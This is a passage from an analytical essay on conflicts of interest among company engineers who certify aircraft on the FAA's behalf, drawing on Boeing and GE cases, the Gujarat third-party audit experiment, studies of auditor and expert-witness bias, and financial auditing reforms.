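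The executives above these supervisors had only a modest financial reason to stop this. Product safety made up about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award to executives for 2022. Models of pay for jobs with several tasks predict that people will neglect the tasks that are rewarded less, although a percentage of a bonus is a crude measure of how much executives care about safety.

Two of the panel's findings concern the FAA's own conduct. FAA staff described agreements between Boeing and FAA managers that overruled both the unit member and the FAA team overseeing the unit, without consulting either. An engineer who resists the employer and is then overruled by the regulator has little reason to resist next time. FAA staff also asked unit members for information outside their delegated work, such as how Boeing controlled its suppliers. The panel told the FAA to stop, since these requests make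 the engineer an informant on the employer. They may also make colleagues less willing to talk openly to unit members, who need that openness to do their job.

The panel spoke to many more people than the FAA had in 2021, but it published no counts. It reported only that "some" unit members described a problem, so readers cannot tell how many did. The panel had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Boeing, which kept proprietary information out of the report. Boeing also arranged the interviews, and some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. That probably made people more cautious, so the complaints that did emerge deserve some weight. On the other hand, some interviewees said that people perceived heated discussions between unit members and the design team as interference, so some of the pressure that engineers report may be ordinary technical argument.

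### How the FAA handles complaints

Engineers who formally complain may wait a long time for an answer. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the Department of Transportation's inspector general reviewed 34 allegations of undue pressure that Boeing had reported to the FAA. The FAA had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for more than 454 days on average, two of them for over two years. Even if the FAA had closed all 20 on the day of the count, the average for all 34 would have been about 405 days. The FAA's notices initially allowed 30 days for its review, then 75 days from September 2023.

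Boeing and the FAA both delayed the handling of allegations. Before Boeing updated its manual in June 2023, it took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation. Afterwards it did so within seven days, but it still left out details that the FAA needed to judge the company's investigation, so the FAA had to write and ask for them. The Interference Review Team's second check added more time. By the time the FAA decides, the aeroplane has probably been delivered and the manager may have a different job.

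In August 2023, some FAA managers asked to let Boeing's unit resume issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 and 787, unaware that another group in the agency was still investigating complaints from the same unit. Managers overseeing the final inspections had themselves said that unit members were most likely to face pressure at this stage, because the certificate is the last step before delivery. They argued that the FAA could not tell whether Boeing's reforms had worked until unit members were doing the inspections again. That was a reasonable argument, but the complaints were the best evidence available in the meantime.

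The inspector general also described an inexpensive way to reduce pressure. When the unit did the final inspections, Boeing could present an aeroplane at any time, so an inspector might not have enough time before the delivery date. When the FAA took over, it required Boeing to schedule the inspections. A company could be required to give its own unit members the same notice.

The FAA accepted all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations, including setting measurable criteria for returning the certificate authority and making Boeing report allegations in enough detail. The inspector general has since opened a further audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade news item *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. That audit could show whether the FAA now closes complaints faster.

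These figures do not show whether the 34 allegations were true, because the inspector general examined how the FAA handled them and did not reinvestigate them. There were also far fewer allegations than engineers who perceived pressure in the 2016 survey, about 200. The two counts cover different periods, and many of the perceived incidents may have been too minor to report. But the expert panel found that employees distrusted the anonymity of Boeing's reporting system and preferred to tell their own managers, whose reports did not always enter the safety records. Formal complaints therefore probably undercount pressure, by an unknown amount.

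### Three cases

The FAA (2020) alleged that from November 2017 to July 2019, employees in two Boeing ODA units in South Carolina, where the company assembles the 787, reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA management positions. It also alleged that managers outside the ODA pressured or interfered with unit members between September 2018 and May 2019. A second case concerned the inspection of a single 787-9 in February 2020. The FAA proposed $1.25 million in penalties, and Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle both cases (FAA, 2021).

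The FAA also said that, despite the alleged pressure, the unit members had fulfilled their responsibilities and made sure each aeroplane conformed and was safe before it received a certificate. This is the most direct official statement about whether pressure changed findings, and it favours the engineers. However, the FAA did not explain in its announcement how it had checked, and it had some interest in the answer because it had delegated the work. In December 2021 it ordered inspections of some delivered 787s after reports that assembly had missed certain requirements. Those aeroplanes may have had nothing to do with the alleged pressure, and a final inspection may not reveal faults hidden inside the structure. Independent inspectors could have settled the question by checking a sample of the aeroplanes that the unit approved during those months.

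The second case was the direct request to sign off a noncompliant 737 MAX, part of the FAA's $3.1 million penalty proposal. The FAA (2025) did not say whether the unit member complied. The FAA was issuing the final certificates for the 737 MAX itself at the time, so the member's signature was not the last check. The incident was one of a series of violations between September 2023 and February 2024, when the ban on interference was more than two years old.

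The penalty covered the whole series, which included hundreds of quality violations, and the FAA did not announce how much of it was for the interference. *Boeing's $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing paid in full in January 2026, but the public did not learn of it until September. By then the FAA had restored the company's authority to certify new aeroplanes. A penalty paid without public notice does little to reassure other engineers who have to refuse such pressure.

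The third case is that of Richard Kucera at GE Aviation, whom the Senate Commerce Committee's whistleblower report also discusses. In early 2021 he was the deputy administrator of GE's ODA and an inspection unit member. His job was to verify that parts, engines and test setups matched the design. In Aviation Week's *FAA ODA ‘Designees’ Need Training*, he wrote that he was instead "pressured to become the fixer" of the company's failures to conform. He refused and then resigned.

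In Kucera's account, nobody asked him to sign anything false. A manager might have thought the request a compliment, since the person who finds the faults often knows best how to correct them. But someone who has repaired a test setup has a personal stake in its passing. The Senate Commerce Committee's report includes a GE "coaching plan" for Kucera dated March 2021, which suggests the company may have treated the disagreement as a problem with his performance. Kucera's article gives only his side, and GE's account may well differ.

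Kucera put much of the blame on executives, who oversee an ODA without special training. He contrasted this with Europe, where EASA had to accept a new GE vice-president before it would renew the company's design approval. Kucera had spent days teaching that executive the principles of certification. He also wanted the FAA to be able to place a badly run unit under an outside organisation.

A reader who had written his own article on the subject replied that consultants can leave a company that presses them, whereas some unit members feel like hostages. Their authority may cover such a narrow range of work that it is of little use to another employer. He knew of one large manufacturer that discouraged its unit members from qualifying as consultants. If he is right, companies can discourage engineers from refusing, without punishing anyone, by making it harder to leave.

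### Engineers who approve designs they worked on

Kucera noticed the conflict between his two roles. Another engineer who helps design a part and later approves it for the FAA may not notice the conflict, and a survey about pressure would then miss it. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing's ODA process and structure did not ensure that the unit's staff were independent enough. The inspector general also found that the ODA programme did not prevent unit members from having conflicting duties (AIN, 2021). On the inspector general's recommendation, the FAA planned that year to measure how often unit members worked on a design for the company and then found the same design compliant on the agency's behalf.

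The FAA does not appear to have published the result. Its plan is set out in Jackson (2021), in *AVS Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office ODA Survey*, a notice to the union that represents FAA engineers. The agency would put six questions to the leaders of its teams overseeing ODAs that certify designs or design changes. Answers would be voluntary and anonymous. After asking about the type and size of the ODA, the survey asked:

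- whether it was common for company engineers to act as engineering unit members
- if so, whether the team leader had any concerns about engineers working on a design and then finding it compliant
- whether the ODA had safeguards against those concerns

The FAA could not have learned the frequency it wanted from these questions. The first is almost pointless, because most unit members are company engineers and the question does not cover whether they approve their own designs. The second covers only concerns, and a team leader who considers the practice normal would have none to report. The survey also went to the overseers, who see a sample of the files, instead of to the engineers who did the work.

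The FAA promised to tighten its guidance in response to the answers. DOT OIG now lists only two of the report's 14 recommendations as open, and neither concerns self-review, so the FAA presumably did enough to satisfy the inspector general. The status of the recommendations doesn't show how common self-review is.

An auditor could get a better measure from the companies' files. Each approved report identifies the engineer who signed for the FAA, and the drawings and analyses usually identify their authors. The auditor could take a random sample of 500 approvals and count how many name the same engineer as both author and FAA signatory. The count would be a minimum, since it would miss engineers who advised the design team without being named on its drawings or analyses.

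Unit members who also advise colleagues on compliance could become more common. The expert panel found that unit members and their colleagues had become hesitant to discuss compliance, and it recommended that Boeing make clear that unit members may mentor colleagues and help develop the showing of compliance. The panel wanted to keep unit members' knowledge in use, and it may have been right that such help need not involve interference. But an engineer who helps develop a showing and then judges it is reviewing his or her own work. Boeing could follow the recommendation and avoid this problem by having a different unit member make the finding.

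### Whether pressure led to wrong findings

A unit member who feels pressured may sign a bad report, refuse, or check the data more carefully than usual. The surveys asked about the pressure but not about what the engineer did next. In a hypothetical unit of 1,000 members, 400 feel pressured. If they and the other 600 both get 1% of their findings wrong, the pressure is unpleasant but does not harm the findings. If the pressured members get 3% wrong and the others 1%, the pressure has tripled their errors. The survey result would be 40% in either case.

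These cases cannot show how often managers behave this way, because each became public only after something had gone badly enough for someone to complain or for the FAA to investigate. They also overrepresent engineers who resisted. Kucera resigned, the unit member at the 737 MAX factory had already judged the aeroplane non-compliant, and the FAA defended the work of the South Carolina inspectors. Engineers who gave in quietly would have little reason to complain, since doing so would also reveal their own improper sign-off.

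No survey compares unit members with others in similar positions. The nearest is a May 2024 survey of Boeing employees, which was not limited to unit members. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024), only 47% answered favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards." The other 53% may include people with no opinion. The result suggests that many Boeing employees felt schedule pressure, whether or not they signed for the FAA. Isolating the effect of dual loyalty would require asking the same questions of unit members, ordinary engineers at the same company, and FAA staff who make the same kinds of findings. FAA staff face pressure too, as the agreements that overruled their own oversight team show.

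Surveying outside experts avoids some of these problems, because they have seen more than one company and have less to fear. GAO did this for its 2004 review of all the FAA's designee programmes. Experts can say where they think a programme is weak, but they were not present when managers asked for signatures. GAO did not find a link between the FAA's inconsistent oversight and specific safety problems, but this offers limited reassurance. GAO suggested that the inconsistency might come from overworked staff, a lack of training and incomplete databases, and incomplete records would make a link harder to find.

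A lack of complaints may mean that unit members face little pressure or that they are afraid to report it. The FAA could learn more by asking them whether they have ever signed a finding that they would have refused without pressure. Few would admit it, even in a survey described as anonymous, but the FAA could use an established technique for such questions. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody can tell whether an individual "yes" is an admission.

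If no one had ever signed under pressure, about 50% of the answers would be "yes". If 54% of the answers were "yes", the estimated share of respondents who had done so would be 2 × (54 − 50), or 8%. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, which is too wide to compare two companies but narrow enough to show whether the practice is rare or common. The estimate would miss engineers whose judgement had shifted without their noticing, because they would truthfully answer "no".

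## Experiments and side-by-side trials of inspectors whom the firm pays

An experiment can detect a bias that a survey would miss, because a researcher can give similar people the same evidence, change only who hires or pays them, and compare their answers. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on aircraft designees. The best experiment on inspectors paid by the firms they inspect concerned pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India.

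### How Gujarat audited its factories

Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The rules looked strict, since the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

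*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all described the audits as unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, should have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported.

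Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a reformed system, which ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of a typical audit and left a small profit.
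- Staff from independent engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which visits the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

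### False passes under each system

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at a sample of plants still under the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with an independent team's measurements at the same plants.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
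| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false passes by about 80%. Each figure is the difference between two rates, so it shows how common false passes were but not which readings were false.

The readings suggest that auditors under the old system often made them up. Auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. A reading in that range passes without looking suspiciously low. Auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the back-checks found, which suggests that they were inventing readings without taking samples, rather than lowering real readings to please clients. The reform did not end the practice, since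 39% of auditors' particle readings under it still fell in that range, against 14% of back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at an old-system one. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting more honest auditors. The same firms reported differently depending on who chose, paid and checked them, which is probably the experiment's most important result for anyone interested in designees.

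Plants under the reformed audit system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves and found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at these plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11, although the researchers had good reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the experimenters' research network, puts the overall fall in emissions at 28%.

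Almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because honest reports changed the plants' behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the excess was less than half the limit. An engineer's honest refusal may likewise do little good if the FAA lets the company find someone else to sign.

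### Which part of the reform did the work

The experiment cannot separate the effects of its four parts, because every reformed plant got all of them. The researchers judged 473 plants too few to test each part alone.

They also argued that the parts depend on one another. If a regulator assigns auditors at random but allows a fee too low to pay for sampling, the auditors will still skip the sampling. If it raises the fee without checking the work, they can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If it checks the work but lets the plant choose, auditors with a reputation for leniency will still win business. The last point is a problem for the FAA, which could add back-checks fairly easily but would still let each company choose and pay its own unit members.

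Some evidence exists on individual parts of the reform, though none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling from season to season, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. The auditors probably became more truthful, but something else that changed at those plants at the same time could also have caused the jump. Back-checks may also matter on their own. Late in the experiment, audit firms reported more accurately at plants still under the old system if one of their clients had recently been back-checked, perhaps because they realised that any plant could be next.

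The FAA could run the missing test itself by randomly choosing some unit members, re-examining 20% of their findings and 5% of everyone else's, and leaving everyone's pay and selection unchanged. The 20% rate is close to the 18% needed in the earlier invented example to make honesty the better choice for an engineer with no conscience. If error rates fell in the first group, the FAA would know that back-checks work even when the employer still controls the engineers' careers.

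The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the back-checkers might begin to collude with the auditors, as models of collusion predict. They tentatively estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, based mostly on assumptions about the harm pollution does. The experiment persuaded Gujarat's government, and since 2015, according to J-PAL, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants across the state, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose the pairings.

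Much of what the experiment corrected was fraud. An auditor who writes down a number without taking a sample knows the report is false, and better incentives can change the decision to falsify it. The more relevant risk for unit members may be an honest judgement that leans towards the employer, since most of them are presumably not inventing test results.

### Judging for a client

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms would favor a company that had hired them. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it. They then decided whether the company's accounts complied with the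 rules.

Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Of the rest, those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in a hundred. The study was too small to measure the gap precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be from under 1 to about 15 percentage points.

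The auditors had unusual reasons to be strict. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". The only difference between the groups was an imaginary client, with no money or future business at stake, so any effect is a little surprising. Years of experience made no difference to the answers.

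Two further experiments tested whether money or loyalty caused the bias, using members of the public, mostly in their twenties. Each experiment split 112 participants into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents advised their clients on the sale of a fictional company, then gave the researchers a private estimate of its true value. A panel of eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million. Agents in the second experiment earned an extra $3 if their estimates came within $3 million of that figure, so they had a reason to be accurate and none to favour the client.

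The sellers' agents in that experiment still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned a share of the client's gain, and some could win future business from the client. These differences in pay had no detectable effect on the private estimates. But with only 56 agents, about nine for each combination of side and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

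In the third experiment, every agent received a flat $9, and the estimates still differed by about $5 million. Some agents never met their client, while others spent a few minutes getting to know theirs. Those who never met their client leaned about $1.4 million towards the client's interest, compared with $3.5 million for everyone else, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The agents knew that their role might have affected them, but they badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the third, 57% of agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the agents were that close.

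If these results hold for engineers, having the FAA pay unit members a flat salary would remove less of the bias than one might hope. But the agents had spent the session helping one side before they had to be neutral. This makes them much more like a unit member who advises the design team on how to show compliance and then judges the result than like one who only reviews. The experiments therefore support separating advising from judging at least as strongly as they support changing who pays.

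### Experts who thought they knew which side had hired them

The experiment by Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, came closer to professional work than valuing an imaginary company for an hour. It studied forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the researchers offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the psychological tests for such assessments, in return for agreeing to do some paid consulting.

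In the experiment, 108 experts reviewed the same real case files and scored the offenders on two widely used measures of risk. The researchers had hired all of them but led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give the same offenders higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, if the scores followed a bell curve, an expert picked at random from the prosecution group would outscore one from the defence group about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

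The experts' ethical codes required them to be objective regardless of who hired them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the gap was much larger on the more subjective of the two measures. This fits Davis's view that a conflict of interest matters only where a task calls for judgement. Allegiance may also influence experts' judgements when the evidence is poor. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises research suggesting that defence experts judge flawed evidence more harshly than prosecution experts do.

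Warning people about bias towards the side that appointed them has done little to reduce it. *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions* reports three experiments, with 143, 139 and 123 participants, in which students played expert witnesses in a child abuse case after reading a letter of appointment from one side. They leaned towards that side in all three. In the second and third, telling some students to consider the arguments both for and against the accusation did not eliminate the bias. A master's thesis at Memorial University of Newfoundland, *An empirical test of the adversarial allegiance effect when evaluating interrogation coerciveness*, found the same bias among 82 people who judged a police interrogation. In a second experiment, reading about an expert witness's duties did not reduce it.

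That second experiment had only 38 participants, so it could have missed a useful effect. Still, the FAA's yearly ethics course also tells engineers about their duties, and better evidence than this is needed to show that it makes them more neutral.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Another common remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, published in 2005 by Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which disclosure made matters worse. Some of the 147 student participants estimated the value of coins in a jar, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others acted as advisers, who could examine the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, which the researchers passed to an estimator.

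Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurate answers. In one group, advisers did too. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the researchers told the estimators this in only one of those two groups. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
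| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may feel it is fairer to mislead someone who has been warned, or may exaggerate because they expect the estimator to discount what they say. Disclosure can help if listeners discount enough, but Cain concludes that they generally do not.

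Later work has been mixed. The entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* in FORRT's register of replications lists Sunita Sah's 2019 study as the one direct replication of a 2011 paper by the same three researchers, and counts it as successful. However, Sah, like the original researchers, found little or no sign that disclosure changed how people used the advice. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, tested the two explanations directly and found support for neither. Their advisers did not think deception was more acceptable after disclosure and did not expect a strong reaction from the people they advised. Deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure.

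*Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) offers a way to reconcile some of these results. It repeated and extended the original experiment and concluded that disclosure can help when advisers know only a little more than the people they advise, but does harm when they know far more. Unit members often know far more about a design than the FAA staff who read their findings, so disclosure would do harm in their case. The analogy is loose, though, because the FAA already knows who employs them, and an engineer who signs by name and deals with the agency for years has a reputation that an anonymous student lacks.

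Robertson's strongest result was that access to a second adviser with no stake in the answer helped people most. This may be more useful to the FAA. In aviation, the second adviser would be an FAA employee or some other outsider looking at the same evidence.

### Alternate weeks at Boeing

The closest thing to a trial with actual unit members began in September 2025, when the FAA let Boeing's ODA unit resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aeroplanes. The unit and the FAA's own inspectors took alternate weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA announced that it had seen "comparable production quality findings" in both sets of weeks. The arrangement ended in July 2026, when the FAA returned the authority to Boeing for all new aeroplanes of both models.

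Both groups inspected the same models from the same factories over the same months. Because they alternated by the week, a gradual change in production quality would have affected both about equally. Comparing one year with the next could not have ensured this. If the unit had been passing aeroplanes that FAA inspectors would routinely have stopped, the two groups' results should have differed noticeably.

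However, the FAA did not assign aeroplanes at random, and everyone knew whose week it was. A factory manager could have presented a troublesome aeroplane in the week of whichever inspectors seemed more lenient, or prepared more carefully for the FAA's weeks. There is no evidence that anyone did, but a random draw on the morning of each inspection would have prevented both.

The unit also knew that the FAA was watching and that its own authority depended on the result, so Boeing's managers had good reason to want strict inspections during these months. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the unit behaves under close supervision than of how it will behave in 2029.

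The trial also tested only final inspections, in which the inspector checks whether a finished aeroplane matches its approved design and is in a safe condition. It could not have revealed a faulty judgement about the design itself, such as the decision to let MCAS rely on one sensor, because an aeroplane with that flaw would still have matched its approved design.

It is also unclear what the FAA counted. If a finding was a fault that the inspectors on duty recorded, similar totals are reassuring only if the aeroplanes were equally good, since a lax inspector with worse aeroplanes could record as many faults as a strict one with better aeroplanes. If the findings came from a later check by a third group, the result would be much stronger. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) describes a comparison of results from Boeing's and the FAA's inspectors, which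 sounds more like a count of faults recorded on duty. The FAA does not appear to have published the number of aeroplanes, the number of faults or the difference it would have considered too large, although it had earlier agreed to set measurable criteria for returning the authority.

### How many aeroplanes a fair comparison would need

Call an inspector's miss rate the share of aeroplanes that the inspector passes despite a fault that should have stopped them. Suppose that FAA inspectors miss 5% and Boeing's unit misses 8%. The unit would then be letting through 60% more faulty aeroplanes, which most passengers would consider a serious difference. The usual formula for the number of aeroplanes needed in each group is

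n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 5% and 8%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

Each side would have to certify about 1,055 aeroplanes, or 2,110 in all. The FAA gave no count, but Boeing was building very roughly 50 aeroplanes of the two models a month, or about 400 over eight months and 200 for each side. The true number was probably lower because the arrangement covered only some of those aeroplanes.

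If the FAA's inspectors missed faults on 5% of aeroplanes and Boeing's unit missed them on 8%, a comparison with 200 aeroplanes a side would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time. The unit would have to miss faults on about 13% of aeroplanes before the FAA had an 80% chance of noticing. An 80% chance of detecting the smaller difference would require 1,055 aeroplanes a side, which would take about three and a half years at 50 aeroplanes a month. "Comparable" findings from 200 aeroplanes a side are therefore likely whether the unit is as good as the FAA's inspectors or noticeably worse.

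These figures assume that someone knows which aeroplanes had a fault the inspectors missed, which requires a second inspection by people independent of both groups. The FAA could then get far more information by counting faults instead of aeroplanes. If each aeroplane reaches final inspection with 20 faults, mostly trivial, and the two groups miss 5% and 8% of them, the formula gives a sample size of 1,055 faults per group, or only 53 aeroplanes.

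That is too optimistic, because an inspector who is tired or rushed may miss several faults on the same aeroplane. If the misses on one aeroplane have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction multiplies the number of faults needed by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Each side would then need about 3,060 faults, or 153 aeroplanes. The number would be higher still if the same few inspectors worked all week, but eight months of production might just have been enough.

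### From an auditor's clients to an engineer's employer

An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one client lost about 7% of its work. A unit member who loses the job loses the whole salary and often the authority to sign. If auditors with that much independence falsely reported so many readings as passing, one might expect salaried engineers to do worse.

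The Gujarat plants could replace an auditor far more easily than a manufacturer can replace an engineer, since they could hire someone cheaper the following year without being asked why. A company that dismisses a unit member loses someone who took years to train, needs the FAA's approval for a replacement, and risks an interference complaint. The company also employs the engineer for much more than favourable findings, whereas many Gujarat plants seem to have wanted only a passing report from their auditors. The 29-point figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often unit members sign bad findings. The finding that the same audit firms reported more honestly under different arrangements is much more likely to apply to unit members.

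Some parts of the Gujarat reform would transfer to the FAA more easily than others. If the FAA assigned unit members to other companies, it would lose the inside knowledge that justifies delegation. It could instead have software choose which qualified member of the same unit reviews each file, so that a manager couldn't take a difficult report to the most accommodating engineer. Back-checks would work well for calculations and measurements. Accuracy pay is harder to copy, because a Gujarat auditor's readings were back-checked within weeks, while a mistaken judgement about a wing may take years to show.

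The laboratory results probably understate a salaried engineer's attachment to the employer. An hour as someone's agent, or a letter from a prosecutor, was enough to shift people's judgement, whereas an engineer may have worked with the same colleagues for fifteen years. But a test rig can check the answers to many engineering questions more directly than anyone could check the risk scores and company valuations in the experiments. The effect of loyalty should therefore be smallest on findings about a bracket's strength and largest on the judgement that nothing else could make it fail.

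Courts can partly correct for biased experts because the prosecution and the defence can each hire their own, and a judge or jury hears both. A member of the company's certification unit faces no opposing expert. If company engineers lean at all, they will mostly lean in the same direction, and adding another signature from the same unit will not cancel the bias.

The Boeing comparison applies most directly, since its inspectors were salaried employees of the manufacturer. Its main weakness, that the unit knew it was on trial, is also the easiest to correct. Now that Boeing issues all the certificates again, the FAA could choose one in ten of the aeroplanes the unit has passed, at random and without warning, and have its own inspectors check them before delivery. At 50 aeroplanes a month, that would be about 60 a year, with enough faults among them to show within two or three years whether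 the unit had become less careful.

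## Statistical studies of financial auditors and industry self-regulation

When Boeing's unit and the FAA's inspectors took alternate weeks, each side probably certified no more than about 200 aeroplanes. Financial auditing offers far larger samples. Every company listed on a US stock exchange must publish yearly accounts with a signed opinion from an outside auditor it pays, so researchers can compare thousands of audits that differ in the auditor's fees, how long the auditor has worked for the company and the chance of inspection. But they rarely know whether an opinion was correct, so they have to infer it.

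### Two kinds of auditor and the unit member

An external auditor works for an accounting firm, which the audited company pays. An internal auditor works for the company itself, checks its records, controls and operations, and reports to its managers and directors.

| | External auditor | Internal auditor | Unit member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | An accounting firm | The company | Usually the company |
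| Cost of losing the relationship | One client among many | The job | The job and often the authority to sign |
| Who relies on the work | Investors | Directors and managers | The FAA and passengers |
| Does a regulator inspect the work? | Yes, and publishes the results | No | Yes, but it does not routinely publish the results |

External auditors look much more independent than unit members, although a partner who handles one very large client may depend on it almost as much as an employee would. Internal auditors depend on their employer as heavily as unit members do, but the employer often wants to hear bad news, such as that a clerk is stealing, because it gains nothing from the theft. An internal auditor's position is most like a unit member's when the bad news concerns a senior manager.

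### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of false accounts. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made four changes to external auditors' position:

- A committee of independent directors, not management, must hire, pay and oversee the auditor.
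- The auditor may not sell an audit client certain other services, including bookkeeping, the design of accounting systems and internal auditing. Tax advice and other permitted work need the audit committee's prior approval.
- The partner who leads an audit, and the partner who reviews it, must hand over to someone else after five years. The accounting firm can stay indefinitely.
- A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects accounting firms. It does so every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years otherwise.

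George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, writes in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the PCAOB is the only US regulator with inspection powers that must publish a report on each inspection. Listed companies fund most of the PCAOB's work through a compulsory fee based on their size, which is a working precedent for paying unit members from a fee on manufacturers.

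Unit members have no equivalent of the audit committee. A manufacturer's independent directors could set unit members' pay and hear their complaints, which would take some but not all power from programme managers. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that the chairs' informal discussions with management still play a meaningful part in judging an auditor's quality and independence. A manager whom the auditor has annoyed can therefore influence the committee.

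### Inferring the quality of an audit

Researchers have used several signs of a bad audit. A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is fairly strong evidence that the auditor missed something, but it is rare and depends on someone finding the error. Another is a missing going-concern opinion, the auditor's warning that a company may not survive the next year.

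The third common measure looks for manipulated profits. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash, such as a sale on credit. Managers must estimate many of them, so they are a convenient place to inflate profits. A standard method, the Jones model, predicts a company's normal accruals from its growth and equipment:

T/A = a(1/A) + b(ΔR/A) + c(P/A) + e

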